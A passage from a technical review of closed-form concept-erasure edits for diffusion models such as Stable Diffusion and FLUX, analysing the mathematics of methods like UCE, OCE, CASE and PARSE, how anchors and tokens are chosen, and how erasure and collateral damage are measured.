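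Sun and colleagues are therefore right that additive edits change the angles between outputs, but erasure requires some of that change. For "golf ball" to behave like "sphere", its output must form the same angles with other outputs as the output for "sphere" does.

### Many targets at once

When there are many targets, their separate demands on the rotation conflict. Sun and colleagues therefore replace the erasure term with one about subspaces. Let $R$ be the orthogonal projection onto the span of the targets' outputs and $R_*$ the one onto the span of the anchors' outputs. The new erasure term is

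$$-\lVert\Omega R-(I-R_*)\rVert_F^2,$$

and minimising it is the same as maximising $\mathrm{tr}(\Omega^\top M_e)$ with $M_e=-(I-R_*)R$. Adding the preservation terms gives another Procrustes problem, with the same closed-form solution. The preservation terms still treat concepts one by one, because preservation needs finer control.

The stated aim is to keep the targets out of the space at right angles to the anchors, but the erasure term does not do this for a single target. In the example, the term is smallest when $c\cdot\Omega c$ is smallest, which happens at $\Omega c=-c$, and $-c$ lies just as far outside the anchor's direction as $c$ does. In general, the anchor only exempts the part of the target that the two already share, and does not pull the target toward itself. This fits the paper's observation that edited outputs may land in intermediate regions instead of at the anchor. It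 may also explain why an empty prompt or an unrelated word worked nearly as well as the chosen anchors.

A special case shows how close this method is to CARE. Collect the preservation terms in a symmetric matrix $K$ with no negative eigenvalues, and give the erasure term the weight $\lambda$. When the anchor's output is at right angles to the target's, the full matrix is

$$M=K-\lambda\,cc^\top,$$

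which is symmetric. If all its eigenvalues are positive, $UV^\top$ is the identity and the edit does nothing. When $K$ is invertible, this is the outcome as long as $\lambda\,c^\top K^{-1}c<1$. Above that threshold, one eigenvalue $\mu$ is negative. With $u$ as its unit eigenvector, the solution is the reflection $\Omega=I-2uu^\top$. Rearranging $Mu=\mu u$ gives

$$\big(K+|\mu|I\big)u=\lambda\,(c\cdot u)\,c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad u\propto\big(K+|\mu|I\big)^{-1}c.$$

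This is CARE's direction with a shrinkage of $|\mu|$, and the reflection is CARE's update with a factor of 2 for every token. With $p$ as the only preserved concept and $\lambda=1$, the shrinkage is 0.6. The target goes to $(0,-1,0)$ and $p$ goes to $(0.6,-0.8,0)$, which turns $p$ by 53 degrees. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.1 reduces the turn of $p$ to 6 degrees, but the target still turns by 79 degrees. Real anchors overlap with their targets, so for them the match with CARE is only approximate.

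### Relocating without deleting

The transpose of an orthogonal matrix is its inverse, so $\Omega^\top(\Omega W_0)=W_0$. The edit therefore moves the layer's outputs without removing any information from them. A linear classifier refitted to the edited outputs would recognise the target as well as before, so a rotation provides no linear guardedness.

Some other edits are also invertible but lose precision. In the example, TIME with a ridge of 0.1 shrinks the difference between the target and anchor outputs to 9% of its former length, and small variations between prompts could hide what remains. An exact redirection makes the two outputs identical, while a rotation keeps the full distance between them. AdaVD's near-reversal also keeps the full distance when it acts on the target's own value, even though its formula looks like a projection.

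In its experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4, OCE edits only the key matrices, whereas SPEED edits only the value matrices. For a query $q$ from the picture and a key $k$ from the text,

$$q\cdot(\Omega k)=(\Omega^\top q)\cdot k,$$

so rotating the keys has the same effect as rotating every query the opposite way. The edit changes how much attention each token receives. If the target has a scaled score of 2 and one other token has a score of 0, the target supplies 88% of the layer's output. Reversing its key changes the score to −2 and the share to 12%. The target's value vector is the same as before the edit, and any query that gives the token a high score again will bring it back into the picture.

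## Which vectors should stand for a concept?

Every formula so far starts from vectors that an editor has chosen for the target, the anchor and the preserved concepts. A user's prompt produces a whole row of embeddings, and none of them has to match a chosen vector. Suppose the editor used the vector $c$ for "golf ball", and the same words in a user's prompt have the embedding $c+e$. An edit with one target then moves the output by

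$$(w\cdot c+w\cdot e)\,b,$$

and the formula controls only the first term. Similarly, a preserved concept with the embedding $p+e$ moves by $(w\cdot e)\,b$, even if the edit holds $p$ exactly fixed. What an edit does to real prompts therefore depends on how well the chosen vectors represent the concepts.

### The last word of a phrase

The phrase "golf ball" has two token embeddings, so an editor has to decide which to change. Zhang and colleagues investigated why UCE had failed on two objects and found that its published code uses the last one. This works well for "Van Gogh", because "Gogh" carries most of the meaning. But when UCE redirects "ball" to "sphere", "golf" doesn't change, so the model receives something like "golf sphere" and often draws a golf ball. After this edit, a classifier still recognised a golf ball in 56% of images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 61% from version 1.5.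 For "cassette player", the figures were 12% and 41%.

CLIP has already mixed "golf" into the embedding of "ball", so UCE is not simply editing balls in general. But it does not target the separate embedding of "golf", which the cross-attention layers can still use. If a location in the picture gives both tokens equal weight, its output after an exact edit is the average of the old value for "golf" and the value for "sphere".

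Editing only the last token was enough for the other five two-word objects in the test, which the classifier recognised in at most 6% of images from version 1.4. The anchors may explain the difference. Redirecting "truck" to "bus" and "horn" to "drum" produces something like "garbage bus" and "French drum", which don't describe the targets, whereas a "golf sphere" is still a golf ball.

Zhang and colleagues reran UCE with every token of the phrase redirected. They report that for "golf ball" this lowered residual target accuracy from 12% to 2% and the preservation drop from 20.8 to 16.2 percentage points. But in their main table, the starting values are 56% and 6.2 points for the golf ball, and 12% and 20.8 points for the cassette player. The 3.3-point drop for Double Projections that they compare with the rerun also comes from the cassette-player row. The rerun therefore almost certainly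 concerned the cassette player, and it remains unknown how redirecting every token would affect the golf ball, where erasure failed more badly.

If so, correcting the tokens made UCE as good as Double Projections at erasing the cassette player, but UCE still did about five times as much damage to other objects. Token choice also affects the overall comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Average residual accuracy over all ten objects is 7.8% for UCE and 0.8% for Double Projections. Without the golf ball and the cassette player, it is 1.25% and 0.75%, so most of UCE's apparent weakness at erasure there has little to do with the null-space constraint. The last token can't explain every failure, though, because UCE also left 63% of churches recognisable in FLUX, and "church" is one word.

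Redirecting every token also harms concepts that share a word with the erased one. In CLIP, a token's embedding depends only on that token and the ones before it, so "golf" has the same embedding in "a photo of a golf ball" and "a photo of a golf course". Any edit to the key and value matrices that redirects "golf" to "sphere" in the first prompt will do the same in the second, and so alter golf courses too. The measured preservation drop does not include this kind of damage, because no two of the ten test objects share a word.

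### The same word in another prompt

The embedding of a preserved concept also changes with its prompt, which is why Double Projections does not preserve these concepts perfectly in Stable Diffusion. Zhang and colleagues give two causes, position and the text encoder's self-attention. Position alone would be easy to handle. If it only added a vector $q_i$ to the embedding of a preserved word, the output would move by $\Delta Wq_i$ for every preserved word at that position. CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens, so an editor could add all 77 position vectors to the preserved list and use at most 77 of the 768 dimensions, although Zhang and colleagues say that such a constraint is generally not feasible. Self-attention is the main obstacle because the context's contribution depends on all the words up to that point, and no short list of vectors covers it. In "An image of Church", for example, self-attention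 leaves traces of "image" in the embedding of "Church".

Editing the encoder's embedding layer, as Zhang and colleagues do in FLUX, avoids both effects because a word still has the same vector in every prompt there. If the edit satisfies $\Delta W_{\text{emb}}\,p=0$, then

$$(W_{\text{emb}}+\Delta W_{\text{emb}})\,p+q_i=W_{\text{emb}}\,p+q_i,$$

and all later layers receive the same input as before. With this kind of edit, the preservation drop averaged 0.6 points for Double Projections, compared with 2.4 in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The drop for UCE also fell, from 6.7 to 2.2. Both comparisons are between different models as well as different layers, so they don't isolate the benefit of the layer.

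The changes that Zhang and colleagues measured in images of other objects suggest that their matrix acts on vectors that already overlap. In a lookup table with a separate entry for each token, editing one token could not affect prompts that lack it.

In the embedding layer, the encoder has not yet combined "golf" with "ball", so "ball" has the same vector in "golf ball" and "tennis ball". The vectors could differ in a later layer, but an edit to the embedding layer changes both in the same way. The exact guarantee for preserved words also applies when those words describe the target. If every word in "a small white dimpled sphere on a tee" is on the preserved list, the edited model produces exactly the same image as before, and that image may well show a golf ball.

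### Which neighbours need protection?

An editor can't list every concept, so they need to know which ones are at risk. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested 25 objects in five groups, such as dogs, vehicles and musical instruments. They erased one concept at a time by redirecting it to the empty prompt, then generated 500 images of each object. They counted an object as recognised if it was among a classifier's top five predictions.

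Erasing a concept mostly damaged similar concepts. Erasing "English springer", a breed of spaniel, greatly reduced recognition of the other four dogs and hardly affected most other objects. Erasing Taylor Swift, Van Gogh, guns or nudity also left most of the 25 objects intact. The exceptions were the oboe and the bell cote, a small shelter for church bells, which became less recognisable whatever the researchers erased. The unedited model drew these two recognisably only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for most others, so a small disturbance could probably push many of their images below the classifier's threshold. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the exceptions were the bell cote and the projector.

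Erasing one concept could also damage a second more than erasing the second damaged the first. We would expect this from the least-squares formula when embeddings differ in length. Without a ridge or a preserved list, erasing $c$ moves $p$ by the fraction $(c\cdot p)/(c\cdot c)$ of the target's movement, while erasing $p$ moves $c$ by the fraction $(c\cdot p)/(p\cdot p)$. If $p$ is twice as long as $c$, the first fraction is four times the second.

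Bui and colleagues erased concepts through training that compared the whole network's noise predictions, so their results don't show that a closed-form edit will damage the same concepts. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) found a similar pattern among styles. After "Abstractionism" was removed, accuracy was lower on styles whose text embeddings were closer to the target's. The paper attributes this to the key and value matrices, which approximately preserve neighbourhoods, so similar embeddings produce similar keys and values. However, a linear map can separate two similar vectors by stretching the direction in which they differ.

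Together, the two studies support preserving a short list of the target's neighbours. But choosing them by meaning alone is risky, because edits degraded the oboe even when the target had nothing to do with instruments. An editor who tests only close neighbours would miss damage to concepts that the model could barely draw before the edit.

### Which anchor does the least harm?

Bui and colleagues repeated the erasures with seven anchors for each target: a synonym, two related concepts, a general term such as "dog", two unrelated concepts and the empty prompt. Synonyms did the least damage to other concepts but also erased the target least. Unrelated anchors did about as much damage as the empty prompt. Among anchors that erased the target, closely related concepts, such as "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer" and "moving van" for "garbage truck", preserved other concepts best in all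 five groups.

This ordering is what the formulas for closed-form edits would predict. With one target, every displaced output moves along $b=W_0(a-c)$, so a shorter difference between anchor and target reduces the damage to every other concept in proportion. For embeddings of length 1, the difference $a-c$ has length

$$\sqrt{2-2\cos(a,c)}.$$

For unit-length vectors, the distance between the target $c$ and the anchor $a$ is 1.41 if the anchor is unrelated (at right angles to the target) and 0.63 if their cosine is 0.8. The related anchor would therefore cut all displacements by more than half, if the layer's weights don't distort lengths much. A perfect synonym has $a=c$, so the edit changes nothing.

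Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), the method of Bui and colleagues, searches for the anchor automatically. While training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, an inner search looks for the anchor $a$ that makes the same loss as large as possible. The loss has two terms:

$$\lVert\epsilon_\theta(c)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(a)\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta(a)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(a)\rVert^2.$$

The first term compares the edited model's noise prediction for the target with the original prediction for the anchor. It is small when the anchor is a synonym of the target, so the search avoids synonyms. The second term is large for concepts that the edit disturbs, which tend to be the target's neighbours. With the first term alone, the search would favour any distant anchor, so the balance between the two terms depends on $\lambda$. The anchor can also be a learned mixture of several concepts.

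In tests by Zhang and colleagues on Stable Diffusion 1.4, AGE lowered accuracy on other objects by an average of 5.6 points, while Erased Stable Diffusion lowered it by 19.5. Accuracy on the erased target was 9.6% after AGE and 7.2% after Erased Stable Diffusion. The two methods differ in more than their anchors. AGE uses gradient training, so it is not a closed-form method, but an editor can apply its findings about anchors to any of the formulas.

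Zhang and colleagues took the anchors for their method from ChatGPT. Some are close in meaning to the target, such as "temple" for "church" and "bus" for "garbage truck", while others are distant, such as "cucumber" for "tench" and "cat" for "English springer". UCE and Double Projections used the same anchors, which makes the comparison fair, but either method might do less damage to other concepts with closer anchors.

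An anchor that preserves other concepts well may not suit the person who wants the erasure. Replacing one spaniel breed with another is enough to pass a test by a classifier that separates the breeds. But when the target is a painter's style, the closest anchor may be the style of a follower whose pictures the painter would object to just as much.

Using more than one anchor may help. In the church test on FLUX, adding "tower" as a second anchor alongside "factory" strengthened the erasure. It also lowered the preservation drop from 0.3 to 0.1 points, though a difference that small could easily be chance.

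### A subspace of phrases

Another way to cover varied wording is to represent the target by several directions. Das Biswas, Roy and Roy (2025), in *CURE*, put the token embeddings from a set of target prompts into a matrix and compute its singular value decomposition. This gives directions $u_i$ with singular values $\sigma_i$. Each direction receives a weight that depends on its share $r_i$ of the total squared length:

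$$f(r_i)=\frac{\alpha r_i}{(\alpha-1)r_i+1},\qquad r_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}.$$

The weighted directions form the matrix $P_f=\sum_i f(r_i)\,u_iu_i^\top$. A second set of prompts gives a matrix $P_r$ for the concepts to retain, and the new weights are

$$W=W_0\big(I-P_f(I-P_r)\big).$$

Das Biswas and colleagues set $\alpha=2$ for most targets and 5 for nudity. If one direction holds 90% of the squared length and another 10%, their weights are 0.95 and 0.18 with $\alpha=2$, and 0.98 and 0.36 with $\alpha=5$. A very large $\alpha$ gives every direction a weight near 1, which turns $P_f$ into an ordinary projection.

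With a small $\alpha$, a broad collection of phrases can weaken the edit. If the target prompts spread evenly over ten directions, each direction has a share of 0.1 and a weight of 0.18, so the edit removes less than a fifth of each direction even with no retained concepts. The directions in a varied retained set also get small weights.

Overlap causes a further problem. In the running example, with $c$ as the only target vector and $p$ as the only retained one, both weights equal 1 for every $\alpha$. The edit keeps $p$ fixed and sends the target to

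$$c-\big(1-(c\cdot p)^2\big)\,c=0.64\,c.$$

The target vector becomes 36% shorter but keeps its direction. If length contributes little to meaning, as Sun and colleagues concluded from their cat experiment, the model may keep drawing the target concept much as before.

### Vectors from the forming picture

*Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models* (Moon, Jun and colleagues, 2026) argues that these directions should not come from text embeddings. Its method, CASE, was called PURE in an earlier abstract, *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models*, which said that paraphrases that evoke a concept without naming it consistently bypass edits based on short text prompts.

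CASE instead uses activations, specifically the outputs of the cross-attention layers during image generation. For most targets, Moon and colleagues write six short prompts, such as "a photo of Pikachu". They run each prompt from ten random starting latents for ten denoising steps and average each layer's output over all image locations at each step. This gives 600 vectors per layer for the target. The retained vectors come from another 54 prompts covering nine similar concepts.

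A singular value decomposition then finds the directions that account for 95% of the variation in each set. With $P_F$ and $P_R$ as the orthogonal projections onto those directions, CASE multiplies the key and value matrices by

$$E=I-P_F(I-P_R).$$

Moon and colleagues derive $E$ as the matrix closest to $I-P_F$ that leaves every vector in the retained subspace unchanged. $E$ has the same form as CURE's edit, but without the weights $f(r_i)$, and it acts on the layer's outputs instead of its inputs. It also leaves in place part of any target that overlaps with the retained subspace.

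The values depend only on the prompt, so the partly generated image affects only the attention weights. The activations therefore add no directions to those in the prompts' values, but they show which ones the model uses most when it generates the target.

This also gives a clear reason to edit the value matrix. If the attention weights stay the same, multiplying every value by $E$ multiplies the layer's output by $E$. The reason to edit the keys is less clear. Keys have as many entries as values, but the layer compares them with queries and never adds them to the output, so a direction that represents Pikachu among values may not represent him among keys. Applying $E$ to the keys also changes the attention weights.

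Moon and colleagues compared the two sources of directions by building one subspace from text embeddings and one from activations, using the same six target prompts for both. In each subspace, they trained a linear classifier to separate the target prompts from the retained ones, then tested it on natural prompts that expressed the target in more varied ways. Averaged over painters, fictional characters and celebrities, the activation-based classifiers had about five times the recall (the share of target prompts detected) of the text-based ones. Recall cannot exceed 100%, so the text-based classifiers detected at most about a fifth of the target prompts.

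The gap is large, but recall does not count false alarms, so a classifier that labelled every prompt as the target would score 100%. Activations also provide many vectors for each prompt, which may give a classifier trained on them more to learn from. An edit also does not need a classifier's decision, because it changes every embedding in proportion to that embedding's overlap with the erased directions.

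Moon and colleagues tested the edits on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark, which has 10,000 varied prompts for each target. In the table, the first number is the percentage of generated images in which a detector found the target. The second is the average detection rate for the nine similar concepts. For nudity, the second is instead a score for concepts with nearby text embeddings. A good edit lowers the first number without lowering the second.

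| Targets | Unedited | UCE | CURE | AdaVD | CASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three painters | 66 / 64 | 37 / 14 | 43 / 59 | 35 / 64 | 21 / 60 |
| Three fictional characters | 86 / 66 | 1 / 48 | 46 / 58 | 4 / 67 | 8 / 60 |
| Three celebrities | 69 / 62 | 0 / 47 | 48 / 59 | 0 / 61 | 10 / 61 |
| Nudity | 38 / 61 | 20 / 57 | 26 / 57 | 38 / 59 | 2 / 40 |

CURE preserved other concepts well but erased the target concept only weakly, as expected from its small weights and the overlap term. CASE had the highest combined score in all four categories. That score also includes image quality and resistance to adversarial prompts, and the latter accounts for much of the difference between CASE and AdaVD.

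On the two ordinary measures alone, AdaVD did better than CASE for characters and about as well or better for celebrities. AdaVD takes its target vectors directly from the text, and the detector found the target in at most 4% of its images from these varied prompts. UCE also erased these targets almost completely. So these text-based edits worked on natural prompts even though the text-based classifiers had low recall. This may be because a prompt about Pikachu or Taylor Swift usually has to use the name, which gives a text-based edit a stable vector to work on.

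The activation-based edit was far stronger for nudity, which has no single name. Moon and colleagues used 50 prompts with CASE for this target and gave it no concepts to preserve, so the result also reflects a more aggressive edit. The score for nearby concepts fell from 61 to 40.

A more controlled comparison used each type of subspace to erase Pikachu while varying the prompts. Replacing the six templates with natural prompts improved erasure with both. As the number of target prompts rose from 6 to 50, the text-based edit erased more but damaged similar characters, whereas the activation-based edit stayed strong and preserved them better. Increasing the number of retained prompts from 0 to 180 weakened the text-based edit quickly and the activation-based edit more gradually. Some weakening follows from the algebra, because a larger retained subspace covers more of the target. The rate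 depends on how much the target and retained concepts overlap in the chosen space, and Pikachu evidently overlaps less with the retained concepts in activation space.

The Pikachu result covers only one character, but tests on two newer models, FLUX and SDXL (a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.5), support it. After text-based edits, the models still produced recognisable characters almost as often as before over much of the range of settings. Activation-based edits erased considerably more, and retention stayed fairly high. These tests are better evidence for activations than the recall test, because they measure the images that the edited models produce.

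### Ranking words by their effect on the image

With CASE, someone still has to write the target prompts and name the concepts to retain. PARSE, the method of Saha and colleagues, searches the text encoder's vocabulary for both and compares words by their effect on the denoising network.

PARSE inserts each token into a prompt such as "a photo of …" and runs the network with that prompt and with an empty one. The difference between the two runs shows how the token affects the picture. At every layer, PARSE takes the root mean square of this difference over all locations, separately for each channel (one of the stacked arrays of numbers that make up the layer's output). It joins the results from all layers into one vector, scales it to length 1, and averages over random seeds and denoising steps. A phrase of several words can get a vector in the same way, so the target can be longer than one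 token.

PARSE first selects the tokens whose vectors have the highest cosine with the target's. In this comparison, two words that push a channel in opposite directions can look identical because squaring removes the sign, and averaging over locations discards where in the picture the change occurs. A second stage therefore uses CLIP as an image classifier to check stored pictures that the model drew for each selected token, and keeps only tokens whose pictures consistently contain the target. If the target is an apple, "fruit" may pass the first stage but not the second, because pictures of fruit often contain no apples.

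The tokens that remain form the erase set, and all other tokens form the retain set. The retain set averaged about 40,000 tokens in the tests, so in practice the software must reduce it to fewer directions. The edit then erases only along directions orthogonal to them.

After this edit, PARSE searches for an input embedding that still makes the model draw the target. Unlike the vocabulary search, this search uses gradient optimisation, although it changes the input and not the model's weights. If it finds such an embedding, PARSE computes its value vector $v$, scaled to length 1, and subtracts the parts that lie in the retained and erased subspaces. With orthonormal bases for those subspaces as the columns of $R$ and $E_s$, the remainder is

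$$r=(I-RR^\top)(I-E_sE_s^\top)\,v.$$

PARSE adds the direction of $r$ to the erased subspace only if $r$ is longer than 0.6. It alternates between the search and the edit for at most five rounds.

This rule protects the retained concepts, but PARSE sometimes finds an embedding that still generates the target and, because of the rule, leaves it alone. If the remainder is shorter than 0.6, at least 80% of the length of $v$ lies in the two subspaces together. The edit has already removed the erased part, so if $v$ still generates the target, that is probably mostly due to the retained part. Blocking such an embedding would mean changing retained concepts.

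Saha and colleagues tested PARSE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with prompts that ask directly for the target. The detection rate fell from 65% to 2% for nudity, from 76% to 0% for Van Gogh and from 96% to 0% for garbage trucks. With UCE, the rates were 23%, 65% and 0%. On captions of ordinary photographs, PARSE raised the Fréchet inception distance only slightly, from 14.23 to between 14.24 and 14.42. These captions give little information about close neighbours. Saha and colleagues also report better preservation of the retained concepts that PARSE had selected, but that test doesn't cover neighbours that PARSE's search misclassifies.

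They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The table gives the percentage of images in which the target remained.

| Parts in use | Van Gogh | Garbage truck |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 96 |
| Protection of retained directions only | 72 | 92 |
| Expansion of the erased subspace only | 38 | 55 |
| Ranking by effect on denoising only | 20 | 28 |
| Ranking and image check | 6 | 9 |
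| Ranking, image check and protection | 3 | 4 |
| All | 0 | 0 |

Taken at face value, the table suggests that the choice of vectors matters far more than the form of the projection, since ranking alone achieves most of the erasure and protection alone achieves almost none. But the second row is hard to reconcile with the same paper's results for AdaVD, which also projects value vectors and takes its directions only from the target phrase, yet reduced garbage trucks to 0% and Van Gogh to 5%. The target's own words are evidently enough for direct prompts if the edit uses them well, so the benefit of the search is probably smaller than the table suggests. For nudity, every version of PARSE left about 2%, so results on direct prompts do not show which of its parts matter for that target.

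Direct prompts are also the easiest test for vectors taken from the target's name. AdaVD left Van Gogh's style in 5% of images in this test, but it left the styles of three painters in 35% of images when Moon and colleagues tested it with varied prompts. The two tests used different painters and detectors, so the wording of the prompts may not explain the whole gap. Moon and colleagues did not test PARSE, whose wider vocabulary search should help most with varied prompts.

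The search makes PARSE slower than other training-free methods. Building the index of tokens took about five hours on eight high-end graphics cards, though the index can be reused for every target. Each erasure then took 10.7 minutes, compared with a few seconds for UCE or Double Projections. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that single tokens and template prompts may represent phrases and context-dependent concepts poorly. A token-based retain set can protect "tow" and "truck" separately without protecting "tow truck", because the embedding of "truck" changes when "tow" comes before it.

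## How much do these edits erase, and how much do they damage?

Researchers generate images with the edited model and score them to find out how much of the target concept survives and what else has changed. They mostly use four measures, and a bad edit can score well on any one of them.

### What the measures count

Classifier accuracy is the share of images in which a trained classifier recognises the concept named in the prompt. Residual target accuracy is this share on prompts for the target concept after the edit. The preservation drop is how much the share falls on other prompts. Both numbers are easy to interpret, but they don't measure damage that leaves an object recognisable, such as a truck with warped wheels. They are also noisy when there are few images. If a classifier recognises the target in 12 of 100 images, the standard error is about 3 percentage points.

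The CLIP score is 100 times the cosine between CLIP's embedding of an image and its embedding of the prompt. Its useful range is narrow. In tests by Li and colleagues, images of Snoopy from the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 28.5, and even a model ruined by an edit scored about 13 on ordinary captions. No particular score shows that Snoopy is gone, because a picture of another dog still matches part of the prompt. Li and colleagues argue that once the target has disappeared, a lower score is a sign of over-erasure. This is plausible, but it also favors their own method, SPEED, which scored 23.5 on Snoopy after the edit, compared with 18.4 for RECE, another closed-form method.

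The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images. A neural network turns each image into a feature vector, and the distance is

$$\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big),$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\Sigma_i$ are the mean and covariance of the features in set $i$. Most of the tests below compare images from before and after the edit, so an edit that changes nothing scores 0. FID is a squared distance: if all the features shift twice as far, the score quadruples.

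FID also tends to be higher when computed from fewer images. After erasing Van Gogh with SPEED, Li and colleagues measured an FID of 20.4 on 1,000 captions of ordinary photographs. Sun and colleagues measured 7.5 for the same method and target, using 10,000 captions. For UCE, Li's group measured 19.6 and Sun's 14.5, so the two sets of results differ on which method disturbs ordinary images less.

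A low FID may mean only that an edit did little. When *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* tested its method CARE with a very small shrinkage parameter, the FID for Tom Cruise was only 4.1, but the CLIP score for the target, Bruce Lee, was still 30.0, close to its value before the edit.

The fourth measure, LPIPS, passes the pictures from before and after the edit through a neural network and measures how far apart the network's activations are. It can detect changes that a classifier misses. When Zhang and colleagues erased objects from FLUX, accuracy on other objects fell only slightly with either UCE or Double Projections. But the average LPIPS was 0.118 with UCE and 0.058 with Double Projections, so both edits had changed the pictures, UCE about twice as much. LPIPS also rises with harmless changes, such as a church that moves to the left, so Zhang and colleagues are right to apply it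 only to concepts that should have stayed the same.

### Ten objects, one at a time

Zhang and colleagues erased ten objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one per edit. After each edit, they measured a classifier's accuracy on the erased object and on the other nine, counting only its first choice. They repeated the test on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, and ran a similar one on five painters. In the table, the first number is the residual target accuracy in per cent and the second is the preservation drop in percentage points, both averaged over the targets. The ConceptPrune method removes neurons associated with the target.

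| Edit | Objects, version 1.4 | Objects, version 1.5 | Objects, FLUX | Painters, version 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 / – | 86.0 / – | 90.6 / – | 79.5 / – |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 7.2 / 19.5 | 7.4 / 21.4 | – | 21.0 / 8.8 |
| ConceptPrune | 5.7 / 32.5 | 2.3 / 31.8 | – | 19.2 / 16.7 |
| AGE | 9.6 / 5.6 | 7.5 / 3.1 | – | 17.2 / 6.7 |
| UCE | 7.8 / 6.7 | 10.5 / 5.1 | 23.9 / 2.2 | 14.5 / 1.1 |
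| Double Projections | 0.8 / 2.4 | 0.7 / 1.8 | 1.0 / 0.6 | 11.7 / 0.5 |

Fine-tuning with Erased Stable Diffusion and pruning with ConceptPrune erased objects about as well as UCE, but Erased Stable Diffusion did around three times as much damage to other objects and ConceptPrune around five times as much. AGE, which also uses gradient training, did less damage to other objects than UCE. Closed-form editing therefore isn't always the least harmful option, although it takes only seconds, which is faster than AGE.

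Double Projections did better than UCE at both erasing the target and preserving other concepts. Much of its advantage in erasure on the two Stable Diffusion models arises because UCE edits only the last token of a phrase. Its advantage in preservation is more convincing. On version 1.4, it preserved accuracy on other objects better than UCE in all ten edits. But the size of the gap depends heavily on three targets, cassette player, church and tench, which account for about two thirds of UCE's total damage. Without them, accuracy drops by an average of 3.0 points with UCE and 1.4 with Double Projections.

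Chance affects these numbers. The results for single objects are whole percentages, as they would be with 100 images each, and accuracy on other objects sometimes rose after an edit, by up to 1.9 points. An average difference of 4.3 points over ten edits is probably real, but a one-point difference in a single edit could easily be chance.

Zhang and colleagues label the nine other objects as preserved concepts, so these were evidently on the preserved list. Their main results therefore provide little evidence about unlisted concepts. Their cassette-player test on seven further classes doesn't resolve this, because those classes may also have been on the list. The loudspeaker, the most closely related to the target of the seven, became slightly easier to recognise after both edits.

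The results for painters need more caution. CLIP had to match each picture to one of 11 to 16 labels, which for Van Gogh included his name, "sunflower painting" and "Starry Night scene". If only the name counted as correct, an edit could lower the residual accuracy by making a picture look slightly more like sunflowers, even if the brushwork stayed the same. Before any edit, only 63% of the Van Gogh pictures counted as his.

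Sun and colleagues ran a similar test of their rotation method, Orthogonal Concept Erasure (OCE), on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They separately erased each of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and used CLIP to classify 200 images per class. Averaged over the ten edits, the residual target accuracy was 2.7% for OCE, 8.5% for MACE, 12.8% for SPEED, 13.5% for UCE and 18.2% for Erased Stable Diffusion.

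This test can't separate the closed-form methods by the damage they do. Accuracy on the other nine classes was 98.6% before editing and at least 98.4% after each of OCE, SPEED and UCE. Aeroplanes, frogs and trucks look so different that CLIP can tell them apart even in altered pictures. Erased Stable Diffusion lowered accuracy to 86.8%, which is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' claim that it causes more collateral damage.

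SPEED's average also obscures large differences between classes. It left aeroplanes recognisable in 58% of images and birds in 38%, but no other class in more than about 10%. Sun and colleagues chose "sky" as OCE's anchor for "airplane" and ran the other methods with their default settings. If those settings used different anchors, part of the gap could come from the anchors rather than the form of the edit.

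### Characters, painters and faces

Concepts that resemble the target are harder to preserve. Li and colleagues erased Snoopy and then generated pictures of four other cartoon characters, using 80 prompt templates with ten images each. The average FID for those characters was 21.7 with SPEED, 25.4 with UCE, 28.8 with RECE, 34.7 with the fine-tuning method Concept Ablation, and 87.5 with MACE.

SPEED's lead over UCE grew as the number of targets rose from one to three. For Pikachu, the FID rose from 16.8 to 21.4 with SPEED and from 19.1 to 29.2 with UCE. This would be expected if small displacements from several targets add up and a null-space constraint suppresses most of them.

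In Li and colleagues' results for painters, SPEED did not have the lowest FID for every non-target concept, although they state that it did. UCE had a lower FID for Monet when the target was Picasso (16.7, against 19.9 for SPEED) and for Picasso when the target was Monet (38.7, against 41.2). SPEED did better in the other ten comparisons.

AdaVD, which changes values during generation, seems to disturb similar concepts far less than any edit to the stored weights. Wang and colleagues claim that it improves preservation 2- to 10-fold over the next best method. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* reprints their results. After AdaVD erased Snoopy, the FID was 5.7 for Mickey Mouse and 2.3 for dogs. With SPM, a trained adapter and the next best method, the FIDs were 33.1 and 19.6. Because FID is a squared distance, a ratio of eight means the features move a little less than three times as far.

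SPEED's FID for Mickey Mouse in the same situation was 23.4. A rough comparison seems fair because Concept Ablation scored similarly in both tests (38.4 and 37.1), even though the tests used different numbers of denoising steps. AdaVD's threshold, which spares loosely related tokens, would explain the difference. Moon and colleagues, who developed neither AdaVD nor UCE, also found that AdaVD preserved similar characters better than UCE did.

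AdaVD adds computation every time someone generates an image, while an edited weight matrix adds none. In the timings that *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* reprints, an image took 1.8 seconds with AdaVD and 0.9 seconds with MACE, whose changes are part of the stored weights.

CARE changes the direction that AdaVD erases to protect retained concepts, and appears to improve on AdaVD further. The table shows three single-target edits, with the CLIP score for the erased concept and the average FID over the other concepts in the test. Lower is better for both.

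| Target | AdaVD: CLIP score | CARE: CLIP score | AdaVD: FID of others | CARE: FID of others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy | 20.3 | 19.4 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| Van Gogh | 24.9 | 23.6 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| Bruce Lee | 20.7 | 18.4 | 7.8 | 4.7 |

The numbers for AdaVD come from its original paper, so differences in software or random seeds could account for part of the gap. A smaller test that ran both methods in the same setting supports the ranking for Bruce Lee. The CLIP score was 19.0 with AdaVD and 17.2 with CARE, and the FID for Tom Cruise was 11.7 with AdaVD and 6.5 with CARE.

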